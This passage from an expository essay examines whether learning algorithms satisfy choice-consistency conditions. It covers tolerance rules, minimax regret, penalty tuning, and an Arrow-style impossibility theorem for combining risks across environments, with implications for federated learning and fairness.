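L(F) = {h ∈ F : r(h) ≤ r(g) + ε for all g ∈ F},

where ε is the tolerance. Take three hypotheses u, v and w with risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and a tolerance of 1. The last column of the table shows a different rule, which accepts any hypothesis with a risk of at most 1 and takes the lowest risk if there is none.

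| Class | Within 1 of the lowest risk | Risk of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {u, v} | u, v | u, v |
| {v, w} | v, w | v |
| {u, w} | u | u |
| {u, v, w} | u, v | u, v |

Under the tolerance rule, u ties with v and v ties with w, but u beats w. The rule satisfies alpha for any fixed tolerance, because removing hypotheses cannot lower the lowest risk in the class, so a remaining hypothesis that was close enough to it before is still close enough. The rule violates beta, because it selects both v and w when only those two are available, but keeps v and drops w when u is added.

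The rule in the last column satisfies both conditions. It exactly minimises another function, the larger of r(h) and 1, which gives every acceptable hypothesis the same score. Settling for "good enough" is therefore compatible with the standard if it means meeting a fixed target, but can break the standard if it means getting close to the best available hypothesis.

The tolerance rule has a long history in the study of human choice. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory of preference for agents who cannot detect small differences in utility. The strict preferences of such an agent form what he called a *semiorder*. van Rooij (2011), in *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, gives the definition, in which a, b, c and d are any options:

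- Nothing beats itself.
- If a beats b and c beats d, then a beats d or c beats b.
- If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats d or d beats c.

The third condition holds for the tolerance rule because a and c are more than two tolerances apart, so d can't be within one tolerance of both. The definition also implies that strict preference is transitive. An approximate minimiser with a fixed tolerance therefore has intransitive ties but no strict cycles.

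*Monotone threshold representations* (Frick, 2016) shows how much of the standard still holds when an agent accepts any option within a fixed tolerance of the best. On a finite set, choices fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy alpha and a weakened form of the weak axiom, which Frick calls Occasional Optimality. Occasional Optimality requires at least one of the options chosen from each menu to behave as the weak axiom requires all of them to behave. For an approximate risk minimiser, the hypothesis with the lowest risk is such an option.

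Statisticians have a good reason to use a tolerance. If two models differ by less than the margin of error, the data do not show which is better, so reporting a tie is more honest than declaring a winner. The failure of beta can even be helpful. In Frick's example, a shopper who ignores price differences of less than ten cents is choosing between chocolate bars at $0.99 and $0.95. When the shop adds a bar at $0.87, the shopper rules out the $0.99 bar but not the $0.95 one. Adding the bar reveals a real difference between the first two that the shopper could not see before. Similarly, adding u to the class shows that v is better than w, and requiring beta would mean ignoring that information.

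A problem arises when the algorithm has to return just one of the tied models. To avoid needless complexity, statisticians commonly select the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. Suppose that w is the simplest of the three hypotheses and u the most complex, and that the standard error is always 1. This rule then selects v from {u, v}, w from {v, w} and u from {u, w}, which is a strict cycle. It also violates alpha, because it selects v when all three are available but w when only v and w are.

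Such rules can still learn well. If the tolerance shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, then under the usual assumptions the risk of the selected hypothesis approaches the lowest in the class, so the algorithm is statistically consistent. Yet at any sample size, three hypotheses may be spaced so that beta fails, which means the algorithm is not internally consistent. The loss maximiser, by contrast, is internally consistent but not statistically consistent.

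A tolerance that grows with the menu is worse, because it can violate both alpha and beta. Frick uses this case to describe people who choose less accurately when they have more options. She cites an experiment in which shoppers picked the option nearest their ideal 34% of the time from 15 options, but only 23% of the time from 25. Suppose three hypotheses have risks of 0, 2 and 3, and the tolerance is 1 for pairs and 2 for all three together. The algorithm then accepts the second hypothesis from the full class but rejects it when the first is the only alternative, which violates alpha. It also violates beta, because the second and third tie as a pair, but the algorithm accepts the second and rejects the third from the full class. A search method with a fixed budget could easily behave like this, because a larger class gives it more to search.

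### What optimisers do in practice

The tolerance model is still idealised, since it assumes that the best hypothesis is always among those selected, whereas training a neural network may never find it. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained two image classifiers, one with 20 layers and one with 56, on the same pictures. The extra layers could in principle have passed their input on unchanged, so the larger class contained a copy of every network in the smaller one. An exact minimiser would therefore have done at least as well with 56 layers as with 20, but the deeper network had the higher training error.

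This result alone doesn't violate alpha, because the 56-layer network was not available in the smaller class. But the larger class contained a copy of the 20-layer network, and training on that class still selected the 56-layer one. If the engineer then compares the two trained networks by their training error, the engineer will choose the 20-layer network, which has the lower error. Alpha fails if this comparison counts as a choice by the same algorithm.

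Random seeds raise a more basic difficulty. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same class and the same data select different networks. We could count every network that some run might produce as a member of L(F). Dean finds this way of reading repeated choices unsatisfactory and suggests studying how often each option is chosen instead. Alternatively, we could fix the seed and treat it as part of the algorithm, so that each class gives one output. But a seed that produces one network in a small class may produce a quite different one after the engineer adds a layer, and nothing guarantees that the two selections fit a single ranking.

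Stopping early has a similar effect. Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data no longer falls, and developers of large language models may stop when they have used up their computing budget. The result then depends on the route the search has taken. In simple linear models, early stopping works much like a penalty on the norm of the weights, so the search has an approximate objective. For deep networks, nobody has found a general formula for what the search minimises. The risk also can no longer be rescaled freely. Multiplying the loss by ten makes no difference to an exact minimiser, but it makes basic gradient descent take steps ten times as long, which may cause it to miss the minimum.

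Large networks also have many parameter settings with practically the same loss but differences that can matter. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more when the images were pixelated. A user with poor-quality images should therefore not treat the copies as nearly interchangeable, as an exact minimiser of the ordinary test error would.

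Muandet replies that such violations do not make internal consistency any less desirable, which is correct as a point of logic. Getting stuck is a defect of the search, and He et al. treated their result this way. They redesigned the network so that the extra layers could easily pass their input on, and deeper networks then trained better.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of calling the property necessary. It covers accidental violations, but the one-standard-error rule violates alpha by design, so even a perfect optimiser following it would violate alpha. Engineers have also chosen between networks of different sizes for years using methods that don't guarantee consistency, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that model selection becomes "extremely hard" without it. And getting closer to the exact minimum can make a model worse, since stopping early often improves predictions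 on new cases. Muandet could answer that the engineer should then minimise a better function. That is good advice, but one function is better than another if the models it selects predict better, and alpha and beta don't measure how well models predict.

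## Learning rules whose choices depend on the alternatives

Exact risk minimisation is internally consistent because each hypothesis keeps the same score whatever else is in the class. Several respectable learning rules deliberately let the score depend on the class, either by scoring a hypothesis against its competitors or by changing the scoring formula when the class changes. Even a perfect optimiser following such a rule could therefore violate alpha. Whether that is a fault depends on the rule, and sometimes on how it is used.

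### Minimax regret

Suppose two hospitals are going to share one model. Each hospital is an *environment*, meaning a source of data with its own risk for every hypothesis. The *regret* of a hypothesis h in environment i is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any member of the class achieves there:

Regretᵢ(h) = rᵢ(h) − min rᵢ(g), taking the minimum over all g in F.

*Minimax regret* selects the hypotheses whose highest regret is lowest.

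| Hypothesis | Risks | Regrets in {f, g} | Highest | Regrets in {f, g, h} | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2, 5 | 0, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| g | 4, 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| h | 0, 9 | – | – | 0, 7 | 7 |

The rule selects g from {f, g}. Adding h makes it select f, although h itself has the highest regret of the three. Including h reduces the lowest risk in the first environment from 2 to 0, which adds 2 to the regret of both f and g there. This raises g's highest regret to 4, while f's stays at 3 because it occurs in the other environment. Alpha fails, since the rule selects f from the full class but not from {f, g}. Minimising the highest *risk* would select g both times.

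Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, note that this weakness has been well known since Leonard Savage's 1951 paper on the rule. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example with the same cause. Ida, a player who minimises regret, is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No single ranking of her actions produces both results.

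This dependence is limited because adding a hypothesis can change the baseline only if it beats all the others in some environment. A hypothesis with risks of 3 and 6, worse than f in both hospitals, would change nothing. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to the *decoy effect*, in which shoppers move towards a product because a plainly inferior version is beside it. Randomising also reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. An algorithm that can choose between hypotheses at random does best by choosing f with probability 0.4 when h is absent and 0.8 when h is present.

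### Why people use it anyway

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes the rule for models that have to work on data unlike their training data. The usual approach is to minimise the highest risk, which can go wrong, as in this small example. Suppose one source of data always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The class contains two guesses at the mean, 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

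The guess of 0.3 is the better compromise, since it misses each mean by 0.2, whereas 0.6 misses one of them by 0.5. But minimising the highest risk selects 0.6, because the highest risk is 0.29 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.26 for the guess of 0.6. Most of both figures is the variance of the coin-like source, 0.25, which no guess can reduce. Minimax regret selects 0.3, because the highest regret is 0.03 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.21 for the guess of 0.6.

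Real data have the same problem. According to *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024), when researchers estimate a treatment's effect from several sites, minimising the highest risk can overfit to a few noisy ones. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, adapt minimax regret to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They prove that a predictor's highest regret over the training environments is also its highest regret over all mixtures of them. Outside machine learning, Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe a growing literature in econometrics that uses the rule to decide which treatments to adopt, and Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid has used it to choose network projects each year.

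Anderson and Zachary also ran a simulation with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing all six costs at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the highest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Minimising the mean of the two costs gives 0.325, the lowest average any rule could achieve. That rule is internally consistent, but it relies on knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, and planners use minimax regret when they don't know the probabilities.

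In reinforcement learning, an algorithm selects a *policy* for acting in the world, and minimising regret can help the system learn the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that always runs to the corner scores almost as well on average as one that looks for the cheese. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, approximately maximising the average score permits the corner policy. Approximately minimising the maximum regret rules it out, because an adversary looking for high regret would move the cheese. Maximising the lowest score offers no such guarantee, since a maze in which every policy does badly can set the lowest score for all of them. In their experiments, training methods that target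 regret resisted the error better than standard training, though they did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

### Separating the baseline from the class

All these benefits come from subtracting a baseline, and the baseline need not change when an engineer adds or removes a candidate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare each policy with the best possible policy for the maze. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) subtracts each group's *Bayes risk*, the lowest risk that any predictor could achieve. If bᵢ is a fixed baseline for environment i, the highest value of rᵢ(h) − bᵢ across environments is a single number for each candidate h, and it does not depend on which other candidates are in the class. Minimising this number is therefore internally consistent, by the same proof as for any other fixed score.

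Nobody knows the Bayes risk of a real data source, so engineers estimate the baseline, and their estimate depends on the model class. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes the procedure that Agarwal and Zhang use, which fits a model from the class to each environment separately and subtracts that model's loss from the candidates' losses there. Freni and colleagues remark that if the class contains the true average relationship for every environment, the lowest squared error in each environment is just the noise. Any two classes that meet this condition have the same baselines, so the rule is consistent across them. Violations arise when at least one class does not meet it.

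Designers can also hold the baseline constant by measuring regret against a fixed *reference class*, even when the set of available hypotheses varies. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, makes a similar distinction for choices in general. A buyer may judge the models in a shop by their popularity elsewhere as well as by comparing them with each other. For the two hospitals, if {f, g, h} is the reference class, the rule selects f whether or not h is available. This makes sense if, for example, h is too large for the hospitals' computers but still shows how low the risk in the first hospital can go.

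Whether the switch from g to f is a fault therefore depends on why h's risk is 0. If h predicts new patients at the first hospital perfectly, the engineer has learned that the errors of f and g there are avoidable. If h has only memorised the hospital's records, the baseline of 0 is wrong and the switch is a mistake.

Restoring consistency does not always improve the choice. One of Agarwal and Zhang's own examples has three hypotheses, to which I, II and III refer here, and a small number that we can set at 0.01:

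| Hypothesis | Risks | Highest regret, all three | Highest regret without I |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0, 1 | 0.60 | – |
| II | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| III | 0.51, 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Minimax regret selects II from the full class but III once the engineer removes I. Agarwal and Zhang concede that III is arguably the right choice, because it is almost as good as II in one environment and far better in the other. Using all three as a fixed reference class makes the rule consistent, but it then always selects II. A baseline that II and III can't come near and a rule that depends only on the worst environment together cause the problem. Testing alpha would reveal the reversal but neither of these causes.

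### Cycles across three environments

With three environments, minimax regret can also produce a strict cycle, for example when a has risks of 0, 2 and 1, b has risks of 1, 0 and 2, and c has risks of 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Highest regrets | Minimax regret selects | Majority of environments selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 and 1 | b | a |
| b and c | 2 and 1 | c | b |
| a and c | 1 and 2 | a | c |

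Minimax regret chooses b over a, c over b and a over c. Majority voting produces the reverse cycle. In each pair, one hypothesis is better by 1 in two environments and the other is better by 2 in the third. Majority voting chooses the first because it is better in more environments, whereas minimax regret chooses the second because its largest shortfall is smaller. The average risk is 1 for all three hypotheses, since the two small advantages add up to the large one.

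Klimenko disputes the common argument that an agent with cyclic preferences could never choose. Pairwise preferences determine what the agent chooses from pairs, but not what it should choose when all three options are present. It could, for instance, rank each option by its average advantage over the others. Here every hypothesis wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin, so all three tie, as they do under minimax regret applied to {a, b, c}. The agent can therefore choose, but its choices violate alpha, because it accepts a from the full class and rejects it when the only alternative is b. Klimenko proves more generally that if the underlying preferences are intransitive, the order of at least two options depends on the set used for comparison.

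Averaging avoids the cycle because the baseline cancels out. If environment i has weight pᵢ, the average regret of h is

Σ pᵢ rᵢ(h) − Σ pᵢ min rᵢ(g).

The second sum is the same for every hypothesis in the class, so minimising average regret is the same as minimising average risk. Anderson and Zachary consider continuous rules that score options by their regrets and never favour an option for having more regret. They prove that if such a rule's ranking of two options never changes when the costs of a third do, the rule must minimise expected cost under some fixed probabilities.

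That result explains what minimax regret gains by being inconsistent, which is that nobody has to say how much each environment counts. Lim and Park show that, under certain conditions, a minimax-regret rule also minimises average loss under one particular set of probabilities, but those probabilities depend on which decision rules are available. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this kind of dependence as a behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning that the decision maker has no settled probabilities. On that reading, a reversal is useful to the engineer because it shows that the choice depends on a judgement about the environments that nobody has made.

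### Penalties that change with the class

An algorithm can violate the standard even with only one environment if the engineer adjusts the algorithm's penalty to suit the class. Suppose f has a loss of 1 and a norm of 3, and g has a loss of 2 and a norm of 1. The score is the loss plus λ times the norm.

| Penalty weight λ | Score of f | Score of g | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | f |
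| 1 | 4 | 3 | g |

The algorithm prefers f when λ is below 0.5 and g when it is above. Engineers often penalise complexity more heavily in larger classes, because a larger class is more likely to contain a hypothesis that fits the sample by luck. If an engineer sets λ to 0.2 for {f, g} and to 1 for a larger class that adds hypotheses with scores above 3, the algorithm selects f from the small class and g from the large one. Each selection minimises a reasonable objective, but the two together violate alpha.

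The worry about luck is a reason to trust the winner's low loss less, but it does not justify this reversal, because the engineer has learned nothing new about f or g. For a finite class, the simplest statistical guarantees add the same allowance for class size to every hypothesis, so a larger class weakens the guarantee for both f and g without changing their order. An engineer who wants to penalise more complex functions more heavily can use structural risk minimisation, which sets the penalties in advance.

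Most engineers choose the penalty weight using *held-out data*, which are cases not used in training. They train once with each of several weights and keep the model with the lowest held-out error. Choices made this way can be inconsistent, even though the final decision uses one fixed measure. Suppose the held-out errors of f and g are 2.2 and 2.0, and the engineer tries weights of 0.2 and 1. Training on {f, g} produces f with the lower weight and g with the higher one, and the engineer keeps g.

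If k is added, with a loss of 2.5, a norm of 0.2 and a held-out error of 3.0, it scores 2.7 at the higher weight and beats g, so the two runs produce f and k. The engineer keeps f, and g never reaches the final comparison. The violation is clearly a fault here, because g is still available and has the lowest held-out error. A finer search would fix it. With a weight of 0.6, f scores 2.80, g 2.60 and k 2.62, so a third run would have found g.

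### Sen's objection

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* observes that we have reason to doubt someone's rationality if they choose apple pie over brownies but switch to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. In 1993 Sen described choices of the same form that seem sensible. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing, but takes one if there are two. Write x for taking nothing, y for one apple and z for the other. The guest chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, which violates alpha.

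The apple choice depends on manners, but in another of Sen's cases the choice depends on information. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea at their house, and you would rather go than stay at home. The acquaintance then offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. You like tea as much as before, but you have learned something about the house from the longer menu. Sen calls this the *epistemic value* of a menu.

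Cases like these motivate Sen's charge that internal consistency is a confused idea. Choices are acts, and unlike statements, acts can conflict only given some aim, value or belief. The pie eater and the dinner guest make the same pattern of choices, but we judge them differently because we can think of a good reason for only one of them to choose that way.

Muandet treats such cases as evidence about people, not algorithms. That is a fair response to the apple example, since an algorithm choosing between polynomials doesn't follow rules of politeness, but it doesn't answer the tea example. A hypothesis with a risk of 0 at one hospital can reveal that the hospital's data contain little noise, just as the offer of cocaine reveals something about the house. The chooser doesn't have to be human for the alternatives to provide this kind of information.

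### Redescribing the options

Defenders of the standard can reply that these examples describe the options badly. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) rank four outcomes for the tea drinker, from best to worst: tea in a house presumably free of drugs, staying at home, tea in a house where people use cocaine, and taking cocaine. Accepting tea from the short menu might lead to either kind of house, while accepting it from the long menu certainly leads to one where people use cocaine. The ranking of outcomes stays complete and transitive, and the menu changes only which outcomes "tea" can lead to.

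For the apple, they leave the options unchanged and add a list of prohibitions. Each entry pairs a menu with an option that some norm forbids choosing from it, such as {x, y} with the last apple. A choice is then rational if the chosen option is at least as good as every other option the norms allow. Sen was not opposed to this kind of repair, and argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that a suitably formulated theory of maximising can accommodate preferences that depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses.

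Both repairs work on any pattern of choices, however erratic, so neither distinguishes the pie eater from the guest. If the norm forbids whatever the agent does not choose, the only permitted options are the ones the agent chose, and a ranking on which all options tie accounts for the whole pattern. Similarly, if redescription counts "f from {f, g}" and "f from {f, g, h}" as different options, no option ever appears on two menus, so no choices can violate alpha or beta.

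Bossert and Suzumura deny that any arbitrary list of norms is desirable, and a defender of the consistency standard needs some such restriction. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This keeps the standard from being empty, but a defender who adopts it needs a view about what is rational to care about before testing for consistency, and so concedes much of Sen's point.

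The problem is easier for learning algorithms because a designer can state the relevant description in advance. We could describe each hypothesis by its list of regrets instead of its name. In the hospital example, f is then (0, 3) in one class and (2, 3) in the other. Minimax regret gives a complete and transitive ranking of such lists by their largest entry. This ranking can be tested, because the same list can turn up in many different classes, and an algorithm that selected (0, 3) over (2, 0) would violate it. But an engineer who wanted to know whether f, the actual model, is better than g would still not have an answer.

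### When inconsistency makes model selection harder

Muandet argues on practical grounds that model selection is hard without internal consistency. This argument does not require settling the dispute about rationality. The difficulty depends on how the engineer searches for a model.

The argument is most persuasive for searches that proceed in rounds. When there are too many candidates to compare at once, an engineer may split them into groups, pick a winner from each and compare the winners. An internally consistent rule gives the same answer however the engineer forms the groups, but minimax regret doesn't. Among a, b and c, whichever hypothesis is left out of the first comparison wins the second. With f, g and h, comparing any two and then comparing the winner with the third always selects g, although comparing all three together selects f.

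Regular updating can do more damage. Suppose a company has deployed a and replaces its model whenever a newcomer wins a direct comparison by minimax regret. The newcomers resemble b, c and a, but each has risks 0.1 higher than its predecessor's increment:

| Model | Risks | Result against the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2, 1 | – |
| Update 1 | 1.1, 0.1, 2.1 | wins, 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Update 2 | 2.2, 1.2, 0.2 | wins, 1.1 to 1.9 |
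| Update 3 | 0.3, 2.3, 1.3 | wins, 1.1 to 1.9 |

The company approved every update by the same rule and, with no adversary involved, ended up with a model that is worse than the original in all three environments. Keeping the old models in the comparison would have prevented this, because minimax regret applied to all four models ranks the original and Update 1 equally and rejects Update 3.

Dependence on the class is also dangerous when interested parties supply the candidates. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option has strictly the lowest cost in at least one scenario, somebody can make minimax regret select it by adding a suitably designed alternative. A firm bidding for a contract could submit a second bid purely to change the baseline. Their construction sometimes needs a negative cost, which an ordinary loss function doesn't allow, so only part of the result carries over to learning.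 But adding h, with risks of 0 and 9, was enough to make minimax regret select f. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one blocks their construction, because a single extreme entry hardly moves the median.

The argument is weaker in other settings. An engineer who searches one fixed class once never makes the comparison that would go wrong. Even when the training procedures are inconsistent, anyone can test the final models on the same new cases and rank them by the results. That ranking is consistent, though it can't recover a good hypothesis that the procedures discarded during training. And someone who gives up internal consistency to escape Muandet's impossibility theorem about learning from several environments may find some extra work in model selection acceptable.

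For trained systems, the set of options more often carries information. If a person asks a shopping assistant to choose between two laptops, then adds a third built for video editing, the addition probably reveals what the laptop is for. An assistant that then changes which of the first two it prefers might be reading the request well. Listing the same laptops in a different order would give it no such reason to change.

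## Learning from several environments at once

In the previous section, minimax regret and majority voting both produced cyclic preferences with three environments. These are only two of many ways to combine risks. Muandet's main theorem is that no rule can combine the risks of several environments into a complete and transitive ranking while also meeting four conditions that each look harmless.

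With n environments, every hypothesis h has a *risk profile*, the list r(h) = (r₁(h), …, rₙ(h)). A combining rule takes the profiles of all the hypotheses and produces a learning algorithm Lᵣ, which must be internally consistent. The rule must work for any risks the environments might produce. The theorem adapts a result about voting that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, with environments as voters and hypotheses as candidates. *A Normative Examination of Ensemble Learning Algorithms* (Pennock, Maynard-Reid and colleagues, 2000) had already used axioms from voting theory to assess methods that combine several classifiers.

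### The four conditions

In the formulas, r and s are two sets of risks that the same hypotheses might have.

- *Pareto optimality*: a hypothesis that is better everywhere wins. If rᵢ(f) < rᵢ(g) in every environment i, then Lᵣ({f, g}) = {f}.
- *Independence of irrelevant hypotheses*: the choice between f and g depends only on their own risks. If rᵢ(f) = sᵢ(f) and rᵢ(g) = sᵢ(g) for every i, then Lᵣ({f, g}) = Lₛ({f, g}).
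- *Invariance to rescaling*: changing the units or the zero point in any environment makes no difference. If sᵢ(h) = aᵢrᵢ(h) + bᵢ for every i and h, with each aᵢ positive, then Lₛ = Lᵣ.
- *Collective intelligence*: no single environment always settles the matter. There is no i such that rᵢ(f) < rᵢ(g) guarantees Lᵣ({f, g}) = {f} for all hypotheses and all risks.

The theorem is that if there are at least three hypotheses, no rule meets all four conditions and always produces an internally consistent algorithm.

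Invariance to rescaling is the condition that most ordinary methods violate. The earlier hypothesis f has risks of 2 and 5 at two hospitals, and g has risks of 4 and 2. Suppose these risks are average errors, in days, in predicting how long patients stay, and the first hospital then switches from days to hours.

| Quantity to minimise | Both hospitals in days | First hospital in hours |
|---|---|---|
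| Average risk | 3.5 for f, 3 for g: selects g | 26.5 for f, 49 for g: selects f |
| Highest risk | 5 for f, 4 for g: selects g | 48 for f, 96 for g: selects f |
| First hospital's risk | 2 for f, 4 for g: selects f | 48 for f, 96 for g: selects f |

Anyone who noticed the mismatch would convert hours to days before adding them. But if the second hospital predicted the cost of treatment instead, there would be no correct conversion, and the choice between f and g would depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

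### The proof

A group of environments is *decisive* if, for every pair f and g, the algorithm selects f alone from {f, g} whenever f has lower risk than g in every environment of the group, whatever the risks elsewhere. The proof starts with a decisive group and shrinks it.

1. **Only the order of the risks matters.** Suppose r and s put f and g in the same order in every environment. We can then rescale each sᵢ so that f and g get exactly the risks they have under rᵢ. Risks of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, become 2 and 4 if we multiply by 10 and add 1. The rescaling leaves the algorithm unchanged, by invariance. The rescaled risks of f and g equal those under r, so by independence the choice from {f, g} is the same under r and s.
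2. **Settling one pair means settling all pairs.** Suppose a group settles the choice between f and g in favour of f. For two other hypotheses p and q, let the risks rise in the order p, f, g, q within the group. Elsewhere, require only that p is better than f and g is better than q. The algorithm prefers p to f and g to q by Pareto optimality, and f to g because of the group. By transitivity it prefers p to q. We left the order of p and q outside the group open, so by step 1 the group settles that pair too. (Pairs that include f or g need a similar argument with a third hypothesis.)
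3. **A decisive group has a smaller decisive group inside it.** By Pareto optimality, two hospitals are decisive together. Now compare f with a third hypothesis h. If the algorithm selects f alone whenever f has the lower risk at hospital 1, then hospital 1 is decisive by itself. Otherwise there is an exception, in which f has the lower risk at hospital 1 but the algorithm selects h, perhaps tied with f. Keep those risks and make g worse than f at both hospitals and worse than h at hospital 2. The algorithm weakly prefers h to f and strictly prefers f to g, so it strictly prefers h to g. Nothing here fixed the order of g and h at hospital 1, so hospital 2 settles that pair, and by step 2 it is decisive.
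4. **Repeat.** Any larger group splits into two parts in the same way, with the remaining environments free to have any risks. Since there are finitely many environments, the process ends with a single decisive one, which violates the fourth condition.

Steps 2 and 3 both use transitivity, which follows from alpha and beta. Step 1 causes most of the problem because it discards all information about how much better or worse one hypothesis is than another. The algorithm then can't distinguish a hypothesis that is slightly worse at one hospital from one that is disastrous there.

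### Checking the statement

Two of the conditions, independence and invariance, overlap if independence takes Arrow's form. Arrow's voters submit rankings, so in his version the choice between f and g depends only on which of them each voter ranks higher. Applied to risks, this stronger version implies invariance for pairs, because multiplying risks by a positive number and adding a constant never reverses their order. Internal consistency extends the result to larger classes. Invariance adds something only alongside the weaker version of independence given above, and Muandet's proof uses the two in separate steps. Dropping invariance therefore does not avoid the impossibility result if the stronger form of independence stays.

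The proof needs at least three hypotheses. With only two, an algorithm can select the one that is better in more environments, and the resulting ranking cannot be intransitive. Muandet also requires at least three environments and says the result does not hold for two, but step 3 works for two hospitals, as Arrow's theorem does for two voters.

Leaving out the fourth condition gives a corollary, which Muandet summarises in the abstract of the 2023 workshop version by saying that the only feasible algorithm "learns arbitrarily from a single environment". This is slightly too strong, because the proof shows that one environment determines the ranking whenever its risks differ, but doesn't cover ties. For example, a rule that minimises the risk at hospital 1 and breaks ties by the risk at hospital 2 ranks all hypotheses completely and transitively, and meets the first three conditions. If f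 has risks of 2 and 5 at the two hospitals and g has risks of 2 and 3, this rule selects only g, whereas minimising the risk at hospital 1 alone would select both.

The gap matters for large models. Many settings of a neural network may classify every training image from hospital 1 correctly, and they all tie if the risk is the share of images misclassified. The second hospital's data could then determine which network the algorithm selects. With a loss that changes smoothly, exact ties are much rarer, so the corollary is nearly right as stated.

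### When averaging is legitimate

Averaging selected g in the hospital example because g's advantage of 3 at the second hospital outweighs f's advantage of 2 at the first. This is sound only if a gain of 1 means the same at both hospitals. Muandet asks whether a new COVID-19 diagnosis system that lowers the risk by the same amount at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and at Siriraj Hospital in Thailand brings the same improvement to both. If we can't say that it does, Muandet argues, we have to keep the invariance condition. The paper calls this obstacle *informational incomparability*. Economists have long debated the same problem about people, which they call interpersonal comparisons of utility.

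Comparability comes in degrees, and even a little makes useful rules possible again. Each row of the table weakens the invariance condition in a different way.

| What we can compare across hospitals | Rescaling that must not affect the choice | A rule that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a separate factor and constant for each hospital | minimise one hospital's risk |
| Percentage changes | a separate factor for each hospital | minimise the product of the risks |
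| Gains | one common factor, separate constants | minimise the average |
| Gains and levels | one common factor and one common constant | minimise the average or the highest risk |

The rule in the second row requires only that zero means "no error" everywhere and that all risks are positive. The product of the risks is 10 for f and 8 for g, so the rule selects g. When the first hospital switches to hours, the products become 240 and 192, and the rule still selects g. The rule fails if the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both risks at the second hospital changes the original products to 30 and 48, so the rule selects f instead.

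In one common situation, averaging involves no judgement about whose errors matter more. Suppose both hospitals belong to one health service, the same loss applies to every patient, and a share p of future patients will go to the first hospital. The expected loss for the next patient is then exactly

p · r₁(h) + (1 − p) · r₂(h).

For f this is 5 − 3p and for g it is 2 + 2p, so f is better when p is above 0.6. The health service can look up p in its records.

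Muandet gives physical, cultural, subjective and legal reasons why comparison might be impossible, but they are not equally good. Privacy laws restrict the movement of data but don't make risks incomparable. A hospital barred from sending its records abroad could still report a model's average error on its patients. Cultural differences are a better reason, since the same rate of autocorrection errors may annoy users in Japan and South Africa to different degrees, and sharing more data would not provide a common unit for measuring their annoyance.

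### Federated learning and fairness

In *federated learning*, many devices or institutions train one model together while each keeps its own data. In the best-known method, a server sends a model to the participants, each participant trains it on its own data and sends back the changed parameters, and the server averages these and repeats the process. The aim is to minimise a weighted sum of the participants' risks. Muandet compares this to an election in which the server has no information about the voters except their preferences, and infers that any federated method must violate Pareto optimality, independence or invariance.

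A weighted sum with positive weights violates the invariance condition, which is often acceptable. For example, if a million phones all use the same loss to predict the next word, their losses share a common unit. The comparison with voting also fails in an important respect, because the server receives the size of each parameter update, which is more information than the ranking on a ballot.

The designer still has to justify the weights. If the first hospital has 9,000 patients and the second has 1,000, weighting by patients gives f a total of 2.3 and g a total of 3.8, so the server selects f. With equal weights, it would select g. Weighting by patients suits a designer who wants to help the average patient, but the second hospital may have little reason to join if its patients will get the worse model.

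In work on algorithmic fairness, the environments are groups of people and the risks are each group's error rates. Muandet concludes that the first three conditions leave "no room" for fairness, because the algorithm must favour one group regardless of the others. This conflict arises before anyone has chosen a definition of fairness, whereas the better-known impossibility results of 2016 and 2017 show that certain definitions conflict with one another.

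However, this problem arises only if nobody may compare errors across groups, and most people who study fairness consider such comparisons central. A complaint that a face-recognition system fails 30% of the time for one group and 1% for another already compares error levels. The theorem is more relevant to how much harm each error does, which the percentages leave out. A wrongly refused loan may be an inconvenience to a rich applicant and a calamity to a poor one, but equalizing error rates treats the two refusals as the same. Someone has to decide how much each refusal counts, and a designer who refuses to decide will end up with a rule that ignores one group or breaks another of the theorem's conditions.

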